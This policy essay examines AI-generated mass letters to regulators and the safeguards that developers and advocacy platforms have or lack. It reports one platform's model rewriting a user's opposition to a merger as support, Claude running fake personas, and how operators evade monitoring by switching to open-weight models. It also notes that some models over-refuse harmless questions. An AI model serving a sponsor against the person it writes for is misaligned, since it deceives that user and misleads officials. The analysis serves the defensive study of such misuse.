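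The price of Objector, the British tool that writes planning objections, supports this argument. It charges £45, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, and its co-founder says it "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford a planning consultant. Politicians also use AI to help them write. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) identified at least one AI-written paragraph in more than 15 percent of British parliamentary motions and more than 9 percent of Swedish ones.

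People with less schooling do seem to use language models to write complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 models had written or heavily revised about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The share was 19.9 percent in areas with fewer graduates than the state median and 17.4 percent in the rest. Outside the big urban areas it was only 10.9 percent. These are averages for places, so they don't identify who in each place used a model.

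It is less clear that AI writing help gets people what they want. In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before fully launching it in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this gap to measure the tool's effect in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. The median petition grew from 110 words to roughly 164, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters judged petitions from the AI period better written and more persuasive. But people did not start more petitions, and the petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract a comment. This suggests that poor writing was not what held most petitioners back. The result may not carry over to comments sent to agencies, because a petition needs strangers to sign it, whereas a comment needs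 only one attentive reader.

### The case against machine-written volume

Critics object to machine-written letters sent in bulk even when every signer agrees with the letter. An official who receives five hundred different letters will assume that five hundred people each took time to think about the issue. If a model wrote the letters, the official has overestimated how much those people care, although no letter contains a lie.

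Bulk submissions also take up time that officials owe to others. The MJ, a British magazine for local government, reports that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. Critics quoted in eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* fear that such tools could bring the British planning system to a halt. Farrell and Schneier expect that if officials respond by ignoring all public letters, other kinds of lobbyists will gain because they can at least prove who they are.

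The access argument is strongest when one person writes one letter, and the volume argument is strongest when an organiser writes everybody's. For the cases in between, it works better to ask whether the letters are what they appear to be than to ask how powerful the sender is. Schneier and Sanders draw the line by power, welcoming AI that helps a citizen describe their experience to a legislator and rejecting AI that lets corporate interests misrepresent the public. Their distinction is right in most cases but sorts some wrongly, because a tenants' association with no money can invent tenants and a large company can openly ask its customers to write.

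### Five questions

1. Does each signer exist, and has each one consented to this letter?
2. Does the signer hold the view expressed?
3. Are the first-person facts the signer's own?
4. Can the reader learn who paid?
5. Does the variation in wording express real differences between signers, or does it hide a common source?

The signer has to consent to the particular letter. Someone who agreed to hear about energy policy has not agreed to endorse a pipeline. A pseudonym is acceptable if a real person chose to use it.

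Someone who first heard of a rule from a campaigner and was persuaded holds the view as sincerely as anyone. But a letter may not express the signer's view if an employee signs because the boss is watching, or if software changes what the person meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who had it write much of the essay were 69 percent more likely to take no side than those without a chatbot, yet they were just as satisfied with the result. They chose to rely on it that much, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people. The researchers also had models edit 86 older student essays. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model told to correct only the grammar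 reversed the comparison. These were small models, already dated by late 2026, but the results show why a signer's willingness to send a letter, even happily, is weak evidence that it says what they think.

Claims about the writer's own life need a stricter rule than arguments do. An official can judge an argument about heat-pump prices without knowing who wrote it, but a claim that the writer's daughter has asthma matters only if it is true, and the official usually can't check. Nina Mendelson, a law professor, argues in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* that an agency writing disability rules should care whether a commenter uses a prosthetic leg. If she is right, a model that invents such a detail adds false evidence to the record.

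The question about money applies to the campaign, so a citizen writing alone, with no sponsor, passes automatically. For an organised mailing, one line in the letter is enough, such as "The Gas Appliance Manufacturers helped me prepare this." Officials are entitled to decide how much the sponsor matters, and hiding the sponsor takes that decision away from them. This holds even though disclosure may lead officials to dismiss sincere people, as some sponsors will object. Supporters' own names and small donations can stay private.

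Variation between letters is the least familiar of the five, because until recently it was too expensive to fake. An organiser can test it by swapping the names on two letters. If both are still true, the difference between them had nothing to do with the signers. Staff discount form letters because they show little individual effort. Organisers can argue that sincere supporters therefore need different wording to get a hearing, but varying the text makes the same small effort look larger.

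The five answers are not added into a score, because some failures can be fixed and others cannot. If the signers are fake, the views are not their own or the personal facts are invented, the letters are false and disclosure cannot fix them. An organiser can fix a hidden sponsor or a disguised source by naming the sponsor and sending one shared text. A dishonest organiser can lie in answer to all five questions, and dealing with those lies is up to whoever enforces the test. None of the questions depends on whether AI wrote the letters, so a sponsor who hired five hundred students to write them would get the same answers.

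### Seven requests

| Request | Answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| One citizen's letter | Write it | The view and the facts are the citizen's |
| A union's template that members will edit | Write it | The shared wording shows the shared source |
| 500 letters from members' own submitted stories | Write them, adding no facts | The letters differ because the members do |
| 500 differently worded letters for supporters who have agreed only to a slogan | Decline, and offer one shared statement | The supporters gave no reasons |
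| 500 letters from invented residents | Refuse | There are no signers |
| Social posts for made-up personas | Refuse | Readers would take them for real people |
| A labelled set of synthetic comments to test an agency's filter | Write it | Nobody will take them for real opinions |

If a bus driver wants the council to keep a night route and gives the model one sentence to work from, the model should write the letter. If the letter needs more detail, the model should ask the driver for it rather than invent something, such as a sick mother across town.

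The union's template is acceptable even if no member edits it, because the council will receive several thousand copies of one letter with the union's name on it and will know that members sent a template. A blank space for the member's own reasons makes the letters more useful, but members who leave it empty don't mislead anyone.

Letters built from members' stories are legitimate because each one is based on something its signer wrote, so the names could not be swapped between letters. They still look suspicious from outside, because there are hundreds of them and no two are alike. The organiser should say who arranged the mailing and let each member approve the final text. The main danger is that the model removes what is personal in the stories. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, making personal accounts impersonal.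 Correcting only the spelling is usually better than rewriting the sentences.

Requests for comments from invented residents are illegitimate, however good the arguments are. A sponsor with a sound point about the rule can make it once, under its own name. Made-up personas on social media mislead neighbours instead of the regulator, and they are more convincing than a letter because they can reply. A campaign can still use fictional characters in a video that is clearly an advertisement, because no viewer will count the actors as supporters.

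The synthetic test set is legitimate even though its signers don't exist, so the first question alone would give the wrong answer. The five questions apply only to letters that someone will read as real, and the engineers who receive the test set know it is synthetic. Filters may also remove citizens' legitimate comments, as a presentation by the State of Oklahoma warns, so the test should mix synthetic comments with real ones and count the synthetic comments the filter misses and the real ones it removes.

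An earlier experiment shows why the label matters. Farrell and Schneier describe researchers who submitted 1,000 machine-written comments to a live government consultation on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The administrators accepted them as genuine. Max Weiss, who ran the experiment, reported that readers could not distinguish them from other comments, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020). The researchers then identified the fake comments and asked for their removal, which was responsible, but until then the docket misrepresented public opinion. Testing the filter on a closed copy of the agency's system would have avoided that risk.

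### Reasons the signers never had

The slogan request is the hardest to judge because everyone involved may be sincere. For example, 500 people might tick a box marked "Keep our heat affordable", and the organiser might want a different letter for each of them.

There is a serious argument for writing drafts for supporters to sign. People often get their reasons from leaflets, sermons and newspapers, and a petition isn't considered fraudulent just because its signers didn't write it. If a supporter reads a draft, finds it persuasive and signs it, its reasons have become the supporter's own. This argument seems right for a single supporter, as long as the draft doesn't invent personal facts.

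Five hundred drafts can also mislead the official about what supporters care about. If the model spreads ten arguments evenly, the official reads, for example, 50 letters about rent, 50 about noise and 50 about the wiring in old houses. The official may then order a study of the wiring, although no supporter has mentioned it. The wiring may be a problem, but the organiser can raise it in its own comment, and the letters add only the false impression that 50 households had noticed it.

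Models also give different reasons than real commenters do. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, then had five models comment on the proposals in 558 rulemakings. The models matched real commenters well in style, but only 18 to 30 percent of their claims matched one that a real commenter had made on the same proposal. About 60 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims concerned procedure, compared with 16 percent of people's. Only 0.8 percent of its claims argued from experience, compared with 5.8 percent of people's.

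Telling the models to write as a union or an advocacy group changed the share of matching claims by at most 2.2 points. Giving GPT-5 evidence from real comments on other rules raised its share from 18 to 25 percent. The researchers conclude that the models lacked information about what these groups care about. Newer models may guess better, but a supporter who has only ticked a box hasn't told them what they care about.

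Regulators give more weight to considered opinions. Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2013), in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, argue that a preference should count for more in rulemaking if the person holding it is informed and has thought about it. They consider the preferences in mass comments good enough for elections but not for writing regulations. When a language model generates reasons for someone who only ticked a box, the resulting comment looks like a considered opinion.

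The organiser can avoid this by asking each supporter why the issue matters to them. If 100 of the 500 reply, the model can write 100 letters from their replies, and the other 400 can sign one shared statement. The official then learns that 500 people support the campaign and that 100 of them gave a reason. The organiser could also use a form where supporters tick the arguments they agree with. A letter can include those arguments because the supporter chose them, but everyone who ticked the same argument should send it in the same words.

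### What numbers can and cannot show

A limit on the number of letters would be a poor way to separate legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. A model that refused to write more than a hundred would turn away a group whose members had their own stories to tell, but would help a developer who wanted sixty letters to a planning board from invented neighbours. Free Press, a media advocacy group, made a similar point in 2021 when it asked federal agencies not to treat comments from the public at large like fraudulent ones.

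The number of messages is also a poor measure of how many people sent them. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a housing application in the English Midlands that drew more than 500 objection emails from one resident, all apparently written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement. The resident was a real person who consented to the messages and presumably meant what they said. The council should count one objector, and it can reasonably limit how much one person may file. Regulations.gov, the main US comment site, already capped automated submissions at 500 an hour in 2023, which protects the system without judging anyone's sincerity.

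Officials still have good reasons to notice when a large number of real people write in. The EPA does not treat comments as votes, but it tells commenters that public support or opposition may help guide policy. Mendelson writes that many letters can alert an agency to a view it had missed, a community that will resist the rule, or a widespread misunderstanding. When the US Department of Transportation considered letting drivers switch off their airbags, many people wrote in with largely unfounded fears. The department held focus groups and decided that the public needed better information rather than widespread permission to switch airbags off. The letters changed what the department did, although the writers did not get what they asked for.

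In *Should Mass Comments Count?* (2013), a reply to Farina and colleagues, Mendelson argues that agencies should take large volumes of comments more seriously when a rule depends on value judgments, or else say openly that they will not consider them. Farina and colleagues think a government should not encourage participation it does not value. They disagree about how much weight to give comments from large numbers of real people, but on either view fabricated comments deserve none.

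The number of letters in a bulk request is useful to the company receiving it mainly when compared with the material that comes with it. An order for 500 letters is consistent with an honest campaign if 500 submitted stories are attached, but 500 different letters ordered before anyone has signed up cannot reflect what the signers think.

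## What should model developers do about bulk advocacy requests?

Developers should let their models help real supporters write to officials and refuse to invent supporters. A single conversation often doesn't show which one a customer is doing, so developers also need to look for patterns across each account and set requirements for the advocacy platforms that buy their models. The large American developers already forbid impersonation and deception in some form. They differ on honest paid advocacy, which OpenAI appears to forbid, Anthropic allows with conditions, and Google, Meta and xAI do not mention.

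### The rules now in force

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying" and election interference, along with impersonation, deceit and spam. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the models for research and internal planning, or to help a person draft a speech. They may not use them to produce personalised messages, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", or to decide which voter gets which message. The page also prohibits "fake comments" and "other astroturfed activity". OpenAI says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

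OpenAI's policy page doesn't define lobbying. A rule on gas heaters involves no candidate, party or ballot measure, so a letter about it breaks the policy only if it counts as lobbying. A company that pays a consultancy to get its customers to write to a regulator is lobbying on any ordinary reading. A tenant who writes to the council probably isn't, but OpenAI gives no example that would settle the tenant's case. If OpenAI treats lobbying the way it treats campaigning, it also forbids a union from using ChatGPT to write a template letter for its members, even though the test of legitimacy would allow this.

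In June 2024 Anthropic had a similar ban, which prohibited lobbying, including "direct communication with officials", and any promotion of a position on an issue. Read literally, it covered a bus driver asking the council to keep a night route. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped the blanket ban from September 2025, because users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

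The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy names astroturfing and forbids fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held". Customers may not hide who sponsors messages meant to influence officials, send officials automated messages at scale "that conceal their artificial origin", or build or sell tools designed for deceptive campaigns. A paid campaign with real supporters and a named sponsor is therefore acceptable.

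Two of these phrases leave room for argument. A member who reads a draft, approves it and sends it from a personal email account has hardly sent an automated message, but a platform that drafts and delivers a letter in one click may have. "How widely a view is held" does not cover the slogan case, where the letters exaggerate how much thought supporters gave the matter but not how many supporters there are.

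The other three developers rely on general rules about deception. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating anyone "living or dead" in order to deceive, which covers a comment like the one filed in Kenneth Langsam's name seven years after his death. An invented homeowner was never alive, so Google would have to rely on its ban on "deceptive actions" instead. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok, prohibits fabricating identities, signatures, endorsements and evidence, and taking "unauthorized actions on behalf of others". Of the five developers, SpaceXSI has the plainest wording against stolen names, and that wording arguably covers an invented story of hardship too.

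Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, an open-weight model, bans impersonation without consent and "false online engagement", as does its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Both also forbid users to present the model's output as human-generated, which might apply to anyone who signs a Llama draft without disclosing that Llama wrote it. Meta can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, so these rules serve mainly as grounds for a complaint afterwards.

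| Developer | Paid advocacy with real supporters | Invented or stolen signers | Hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Appears to forbid it as lobbying | Forbids both | No separate rule |
| Anthropic | Allows it | Forbids both and names astroturfing | Forbids it |
| Google | Not mentioned | Forbids both if meant to deceive | No separate rule |
| SpaceXSI | Not mentioned | Forbids both | No separate rule |
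| Meta, for Llama | Not mentioned | Forbids stolen names, and invented ones as fake engagement | No separate rule |

Anthropic's approach is better than a ban like OpenAI's. A ban is simple and spares the company from judging which campaigns are honest, but unless the developer enforces it well, it mostly affects people who follow rules. A union's lawyer will read the terms and tell the union to stop, while a sponsor willing to forge signatures will ignore them.

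### What the developers ask of the model

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec let the model write persuasive political material for a general audience but require it to refuse material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. That rule protects voters from manipulation but does little for a regulator who receives 500 ordinary letters from people who don't exist, so the ban on deception has to cover that case.

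Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies its strict honesty rules to Claude's own sincere assertions. A persuasive letter written for somebody else is not a lie by Claude, so whether to write it depends on the harm it might do. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same request and choosing the response that would work best for all of them. Nearly everyone who asks for one letter to the council is a resident with an opinion, but hardly anyone who asks for 500 letters from made-up residents has an honest use for them. Engineers testing a filter are an exception, and they can explain that purpose in the request.

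The constitution also tells Claude not to let a business that deploys it turn it against the people using the product. That principle applies to what happened to Rachel Antell, who typed a message opposing the Paramount merger and got back a letter supporting it. Nobody outside the company knows which model wrote that letter. Whichever it was, it most likely received both her 14-word message and the sponsor's instructions, so it could have detected the conflict without investigating.

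### Enforcement so far

OpenAI's early enforcement targeted identifiable companies with products. In 2023 it objected to how a Washington firm was advertising ChatGPT for political use. Futurism's *This is what it took?* called this the first known time OpenAI had policed a third party's advertising, and said OpenAI was building a classifier to flag political use. OpenAI later banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated presidential candidate Dean Phillips, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*.

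OpenAI did less well at enforcing its rules with ordinary users. In 2023 the Washington Post got ChatGPT to write political messages that the rules prohibited, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The Mozilla Foundation produced campaign advertisements personalised for particular groups in about five minutes with a standard subscription.

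Those tests used models that are long out of date. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the 2024 source of the earlier figures on Russia's Internet Research Agency, describes a larger test in which 13 models received 2,200 requests for disinformation about British politics. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections, and they were more likely to refuse requests written from a right-wing perspective. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of late-2026 models on letters to officials, and the election results may not carry over.

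Both companies have also described commercial influence operations that they shut down. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on Stoic, an Israeli political consultancy whose network posted generated comments and articles on several platforms. OpenAI rated the operation's impact 2 on a six-point scale, meaning the posts had attracted almost nobody outside the network. In April 2025 Anthropic described a service that ran more than 100 fake personas for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each persona should like, share or comment. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

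These measures of reach suit social media, where a post fails if nobody shares it. A letter to a regulator needs only one reader, so an operation with no measurable reach could still fill a docket. The reports also cover only the operations that the companies caught, so they don't show how many the companies missed.

### What a conversation shows, and what an account shows

A model can judge a request only from the text it receives. If a customer asks for letters from 60 imaginary neighbours, or wants the wording varied so that staff won't notice a common source, the purpose is clear. The model can also tell whether the customer has supplied anything from the signers. It can't check whether a named signer exists or agreed to the letter, or who is paying.

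On an advocacy platform, the model usually has even less information. The platform's software may send a separate request for each supporter, so each one looks like a citizen asking for help with one letter. The model could process twenty thousand of these requests without ever receiving a bulk order.

A developer's account records can reveal patterns that individual requests don't, such as one customer generating 20,000 letters in a week, all to the same air-quality board and with the same talking points. The records don't show whether the signers consented, since an honest union and a forger would produce much the same record. They may also be incomplete if a customer spreads the work over several accounts. Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection, and OpenAI requires services that resell direct access to its models to get its approval.

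### How much monitoring costs a sponsor

Musser's cost model also covers what happens when a developer monitors for misuse and closes accounts. In the model, each time the operator is caught, setting up a new account takes between half an hour and two hours of work, which costs $6.84 on average. Monitoring therefore adds about 0.7 cents to the cost of a draft if the developer catches one draft in 1,000. If it catches one in 100, monitoring adds about 7 cents, not far below the 9.8 cents it cost to generate and read a draft in the earlier example.

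Catching some of the model's drafts can make it not worth using if the operator's only alternative is to pay human writers. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, Musser estimates that catching 4 percent of drafts would be enough, with a 95 percent range of 0.9 to 12 percent.

An open-weight model gives the operator another way out. The operator will stay with the monitored model only while

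Pλ < (w/(aL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

where P is the cost of getting caught, λ is the chance of it for each draft, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of usable drafts from the monitored model and the open one. The first bracket is the cost of generating and reading a draft, as before. If the open model is 90 percent as reliable, the last fraction is one-ninth, so monitoring can add at most about 1.1 cents to a 9.8-cent draft before the operator switches. Musser puts the most that monitoring could cost in that situation at under $250,000 over a campaign of ten million posts, or less than 2.5 cents a post.

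Suppose a sponsor wants 20,000 advocacy letters, and 90 percent of the monitored model's drafts are usable compared with 81 percent of the open model's. Switching to the open model means reading about 2,500 more drafts, which costs roughly $1,000 at a minute each and $25 an hour. It costs even less if the sponsor doesn't read the drafts. By comparison, finding 20,000 willing signers costs about $57,000.

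Musser's own discussion gives reasons to monitor anyway. Propagandists often don't choose the cheapest method. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that the operators were using the most convenient model and not checking its output. Faked video remained a small part of Russian operations for years after convincing fakes became possible, and ease of use seems to have mattered more than technical capability. Musser adds that someone whose first attempt fails may not seriously try another model.

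This applies even more to small sponsors. A property developer who wants sixty letters from imaginary neighbours will probably ask whichever chatbot is already open. A refusal removes the easiest route, and some people will give up, especially if the model explains that forging the letters may be illegal.

Monitoring also preserves evidence of what customers wanted, because investigators could read their stored requests for letters from invented residents.

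The cost of getting caught also depends on the customer. Musser's $6.84 estimate is for an anonymous operator who can return with a new email address. An advocacy platform has a company name, a bank account and clients who expect the service to work next week. Losing access could be far worse for it than losing a couple of hours, so a much lower chance of detection would be enough to influence it.

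### Asking who will sign

The model should handle the cases it can judge from the text. It should write a single letter without asking for proof. When a bulk request includes no material from the signers, it should ask who will sign and whether they have given their own reasons. It can then apply the legitimacy test by declining to write for invented signers.

When a platform's instructions conflict with what a signer has written, the model should follow the signer or stop. This rule would have prevented the letter that Antell received, and a model can apply it using only the information in the conversation.

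A dishonest sponsor can answer that all 500 people are real. Asking whether they are real still has some value, because the lie goes on record and the sponsor can no longer claim to have misunderstood the rules. It also gives a careless organiser a reason to go back and ask the supporters.

Asking honest customers a question burdens them much less than refusing their requests. A tenants' group can answer in a minute, whereas a refusal could make it miss the comment deadline. A cautious rule can block people the developer never meant to stop, as Anthropic's old ban shows. Asking about every letter would still be a nuisance, so whether the model asks should depend on what is missing from the request.

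None of this requires giving the model signers' names. An organiser can replace each name with a number and add the names after the letters come back, which keeps a list of named people's political opinions out of the developer's records.

A developer can easily test even-handedness at this stage by writing matched requests that differ only in the cause, such as letters for and against the gas-heater rules, or letters from a union and a trade association. A few dozen examples would show little. If the model refused 5 percent of requests on one side and 10 percent on the other, the developer would need about 430 requests per side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

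Developers could use the seven requests in the legitimacy test as a benchmark for the rest of the model's behaviour, changing the wording so that models cannot learn the answers. A good model would refuse few of the honest requests and most of those with invented signers. Both rates are needed because a model could achieve the first by refusing nothing and the second by refusing everything.

### Reviewing accounts

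Developers should look for combinations of signs when they review accounts, because flagging accounts on volume alone would catch every large membership group. Thousands of letters to one agency become suspicious when the instructions also tell the model to make up family details or disguise a shared source. Reviewers should not consider the topic or the side taken.

Even a good detector will flag many honest campaigns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 accounts produce letters to officials in bulk and 500 of them run astroturf campaigns. A detector that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will flag 400 astroturf accounts and 475 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be honest. The real share of astroturf accounts could be lower than the 5 percent in this example. In 2024 Anthropic found that fewer than 1 percent of conversations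 in its Claude app concerned elections, and that only a small proportion of those broke its rules.

The developer should therefore respond to a flag by asking the customer for information, such as records of how a sample of signers gave their consent. It can suspend the account if the customer refuses or the records are false. Anthropic already allows for warnings and limits short of suspension, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. An appeal that takes three weeks is not much use during a comment period, so a person should decide these cases quickly.

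Reviewing stored requests raises a bigger privacy problem than the conversation itself. Letters to officials can reveal the signer's politics, health or immigration status, and a government that wanted to know who opposed it could demand them. Staff should start with request counts and repeated instructions, and read individual letters only if those raise suspicion. Developers should keep flagged orders long enough for an investigation and delete the rest on the normal schedule. These limits will let some forgers escape, but that seems better than building a store of citizens' complaints.

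The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success because it could rise with more abuse, better detection or more mistakes. It would be more informative for outside testers to run a mixture of honest and fake campaigns through ordinary accounts, and for the developer to publish what share of each it flagged. The developer should also publish how many appeals succeeded and whether it flagged one side of the same disputes more often than the other. If fake campaigns for businesses get through more often than fake campaigns for environmental groups, the review is biased even if the rules are neutral.

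### Holding platforms to terms

Developers already hold deployers responsible for some of what happens on the deployers' products. Meta's August 2026 terms for its hosted models, archived by ConductAtlas, make businesses responsible for their end users' compliance and forbid them from knowingly helping those users break the rules. SpaceXSI forbids customers from running websites that sell output its policy prohibits.

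Anthropic comes closest to addressing the advocacy industry with its ban on tools "designed to facilitate or enable deceptive campaigns". But hardly any platforms are designed for deception, and the ban probably wouldn't cover software that serves both honest and dishonest clients.

The contract should instead require a platform to get each signer's agreement to the particular letter, identify the sponsor, keep records of both, and produce a sample when the developer asks. A platform could not then defend itself by saying it didn't know, which is how the broadband companies avoided a penalty. Each platform can choose its own safeguards as long as it meets these four duties.

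Such terms would burden small platforms and volunteer groups most, so a developer could require the records only for campaigns of more than, say, 500 letters. A forger could stay below that threshold, but the ban on invented signers would apply at any size. Some platforms would avoid the contract by switching to an open-weight model, though an established company would then have to explain to clients why it had left a supplier that asked for proof of consent.

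The platform should hold the consent records and show the developer only the sample. The price tier also affects privacy. Meta may train its models on what customers send to its discounted models, and its terms bar customers from sending personal information to them. An advocacy platform that asks supporters about their illnesses or debts would break those terms if it sent the answers to a discounted model.

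To be even-handed, developers must apply the same clause to every customer, and exceptions are the main threat to this. OpenAI may grant selected partners case-by-case permission for uses that it otherwise prohibits. If it did so for lobbying, a large trade association could get a tool that the tenants opposing it were not allowed to use. Developers that make such exceptions for advocacy should publish who has them and on what conditions.

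The best test of the contract is whether signers recognise their letters. After each large campaign, a platform could contact a random sample of signers and send the developer the results. If it reached 100 signers and none denied sending the letter, the share of unauthorised letters would probably be below 3 percent, assuming the people who answered were typical. Platforms are more likely to get answers than an air district is, because they have recently been in touch with the signers. If a platform can't reach its own signers a week after they supposedly signed, the developer has good reason to ask for the records.

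## What should advocacy platforms and other deployers do?

An advocacy platform can do more than a developer to keep a campaign honest, because it deals with the signers directly. It should tell them who is paying, ask what they think before it drafts anything, write only from facts they supply, and leave them to read and send the letters themselves. Several platforms already promise some of these safeguards, and outsiders can test most of the promises without the platform's help. But clients pay for letters, and each safeguard will reduce the number they get.

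### One letter, from the first text to the inbox

Suppose a group of heater manufacturers hires a platform to get plumbers to write to a state regulator, and a plumber in Bakersfield receives a text.

The text message to the plumber should name the manufacturers paying for the campaign. FiscalNote, which operates VoterVoice, requires people to opt in before anyone texts them through its platforms, but the plumber can opt in without learning who is paying. The platform's invoice may not identify the funder either, because the client could be a front group. Platforms should therefore require clients by contract to declare who funds the campaign, and should include that name in the text.

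The link in the text leads to a form. Before it shows any draft, the form should ask whether the plumber is for the rule, against it or undecided, and why. The manufacturers can make their case first, as any campaigner would. *Introducing the AI Writer* (2023) describes a tool that works in this order, built by Resistbot, a service that lets people write to officials by text message. The user supplies a news article or a bill number and explains their position in a sentence or two before the model writes a draft.

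Quorum's software also starts with a question, such as "Why does this issue matter to you?", then reworks the answer into a message "aligned with the campaign's goal", according to Quorum's *AI-Powered Personalization Is the New Standard in Grassroots Advocacy* (2025). This helps a plumber who agrees with the campaign but writes badly. If the plumber disagrees, the software could produce a letter like the one Rachel Antell received, which stated the opposite of her view of the Paramount merger. It should instead explain that the campaign helps only with letters against the rule, and stop.

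The model drafts from the plumber's answers and the manufacturers' fact sheet. Sentences about the rule can use both, but sentences about the plumber's own life and work should use only the answers. A platform could have a second model trace each personal statement to an answer and delete any that has no source. Liberty in North Korea, a non-profit that helps refugees, already applies a strict version of this standard to its own publications. Its *AI Policy* rules out using AI to generate first-hand experiences or to paraphrase direct quotes.

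Legisletter, an American advocacy platform, makes the clearest promise of this kind among the vendors. Its page *The AI Behind the Letter* says the AI will not invent a persona, a salary figure or an anecdote, and that if supporters share nothing about themselves, the comment will make the argument without pretending to be from someone affected. But the same page promises that every comment will differ in length, angle and the provisions it cites, and offers to "flood a regulatory docket with unique, substantive public comments". If 500 plumbers gave no reasons, they would therefore appear to have 500 different ones, which would hide the comments' common source even though the software had invented no personal facts.

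The plumber should then read the letter, correct it and send it. Legisletter tells public affairs firms that signers can edit every word before submitting. In *Association Advocacy*, it also advertises an average of 90 seconds from click to submitted letter. Most adults would need about a minute of that to read a 250-word letter, leaving half a minute to enter a name and address and answer any questions. The average may include short letters and forms that were already filled in, but it suggests many people barely read what they send. A platform could slow them down where it matters by listing the personal statements separately and asking signers to confirm each one.

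Approval by the client's staff is not enough. When Quorum launched an agent that builds a letter campaign from a web link, it promised that nothing would go live without human review (Quorum, 2026). The reviewers are the campaign team, who can tell whether a letter matches the organisation's message but not whether it is true of the person sending it.

The platform should keep each person's answers, the exact text they approved, the time, their IP address and a copy of the page that named the sponsor. A spreadsheet row marked "agreed" is not enough, since that was all the net neutrality lead generators needed to fake. The platform should keep these records until the rule is final and the deadline for challenging it in court has passed. It should get separate permission before using a person's story for anything else. Quorum saves each response as data that can guide later outreach, although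 it says it does not train its models on the responses.

Platforms can keep such records without publishing names. Harris (2019), a former congressional lawyer who founded the platform POPVOX, told a House committee about a design that kept users anonymous to the public but gave lawmakers their real names and addresses.

Finally, platforms should tell the regulator that a campaign organised the letter and that a model helped to write it. Congress can already identify campaign mail. Vendors send it to the House through a dedicated channel, which also stops it from swamping individual letters, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Communicating with Congress*. The Senate requires a campaign number on every message. Either chamber could add a field for the sponsor and another for AI drafting. State regulators and local boards mostly receive ordinary email, so the platform would have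 to add a line to the letter, such as "The Gas Appliance Manufacturers organised this campaign. The facts about my work are mine, and software drafted the rest."

Other deployers need only the safeguards that fit their part of the process. A company whose AI agent answers voters' texts should name the sponsor and record people's real answers. A general writing assistant that helps one tenant complain to the council has no sponsor to disclose, but it still shouldn't make up details, such as a sick child, to strengthen the complaint.

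### Tests an outsider can run

Antell found the fault in the Paramount letters by typing in the opposite view. Journalists, agencies and rival campaigns can do the same and test the other safeguards.

| Safeguard | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor named | Read the first message and the page it links to | No payer, or a group whose funders are secret |
| Position comes first | Enter the opposite view | The draft reverses it |
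| Only the signer's facts | Agree, but give no personal details | The draft contains a memory, job or relative |
| No disguised source | Have two people enter identical answers | The drafts give different reasons |
| Signer sends the letter | Fill in the form and close it without sending | The official receives a letter anyway |
| Consent recorded | Send a letter, then ask the platform for its record | The record is missing or lacks the final text |
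| Recipient told | Ask the official's office what arrived | Nothing mentions the campaign or the model |

A platform passes the opposite-view test if it keeps the user's opposing view in the draft or declines to write one. Ashley Smith noticed in Knox County that she would get a draft only if she supported the cameras. A campaign is entitled to work that way as long as the form makes it clear. Legisletter's comments on regulations would probably fail the identical-answers test by design.

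Passing one trial proves little, because models don't write the same thing every time. If a tool invents a personal detail in a tenth of its drafts, a tester who tries it once has a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. Trying it 29 times cuts that chance to about 5 percent.

Testers should use their own names and stop before sending, or arrange the last three tests with an office that has agreed to take part. They should also save a copy of every page, because pages can disappear. Antell writes in The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* that she found the Flock campaign on the Neighbors for Strong Communities website, and that it was gone when she returned two days later. A platform could behave better when it recognises a tester, so tests by ordinary recipients are better evidence than a demonstration arranged by the vendor.

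### How many signers to contact

None of these tests will find a forged signature, because a forger doesn't need to use the form. To find forgeries, somebody has to contact a random sample of the people named on the letters the official received.

If a share p of the signatures is forged, the chance that n randomly chosen signers include at least one forgery is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

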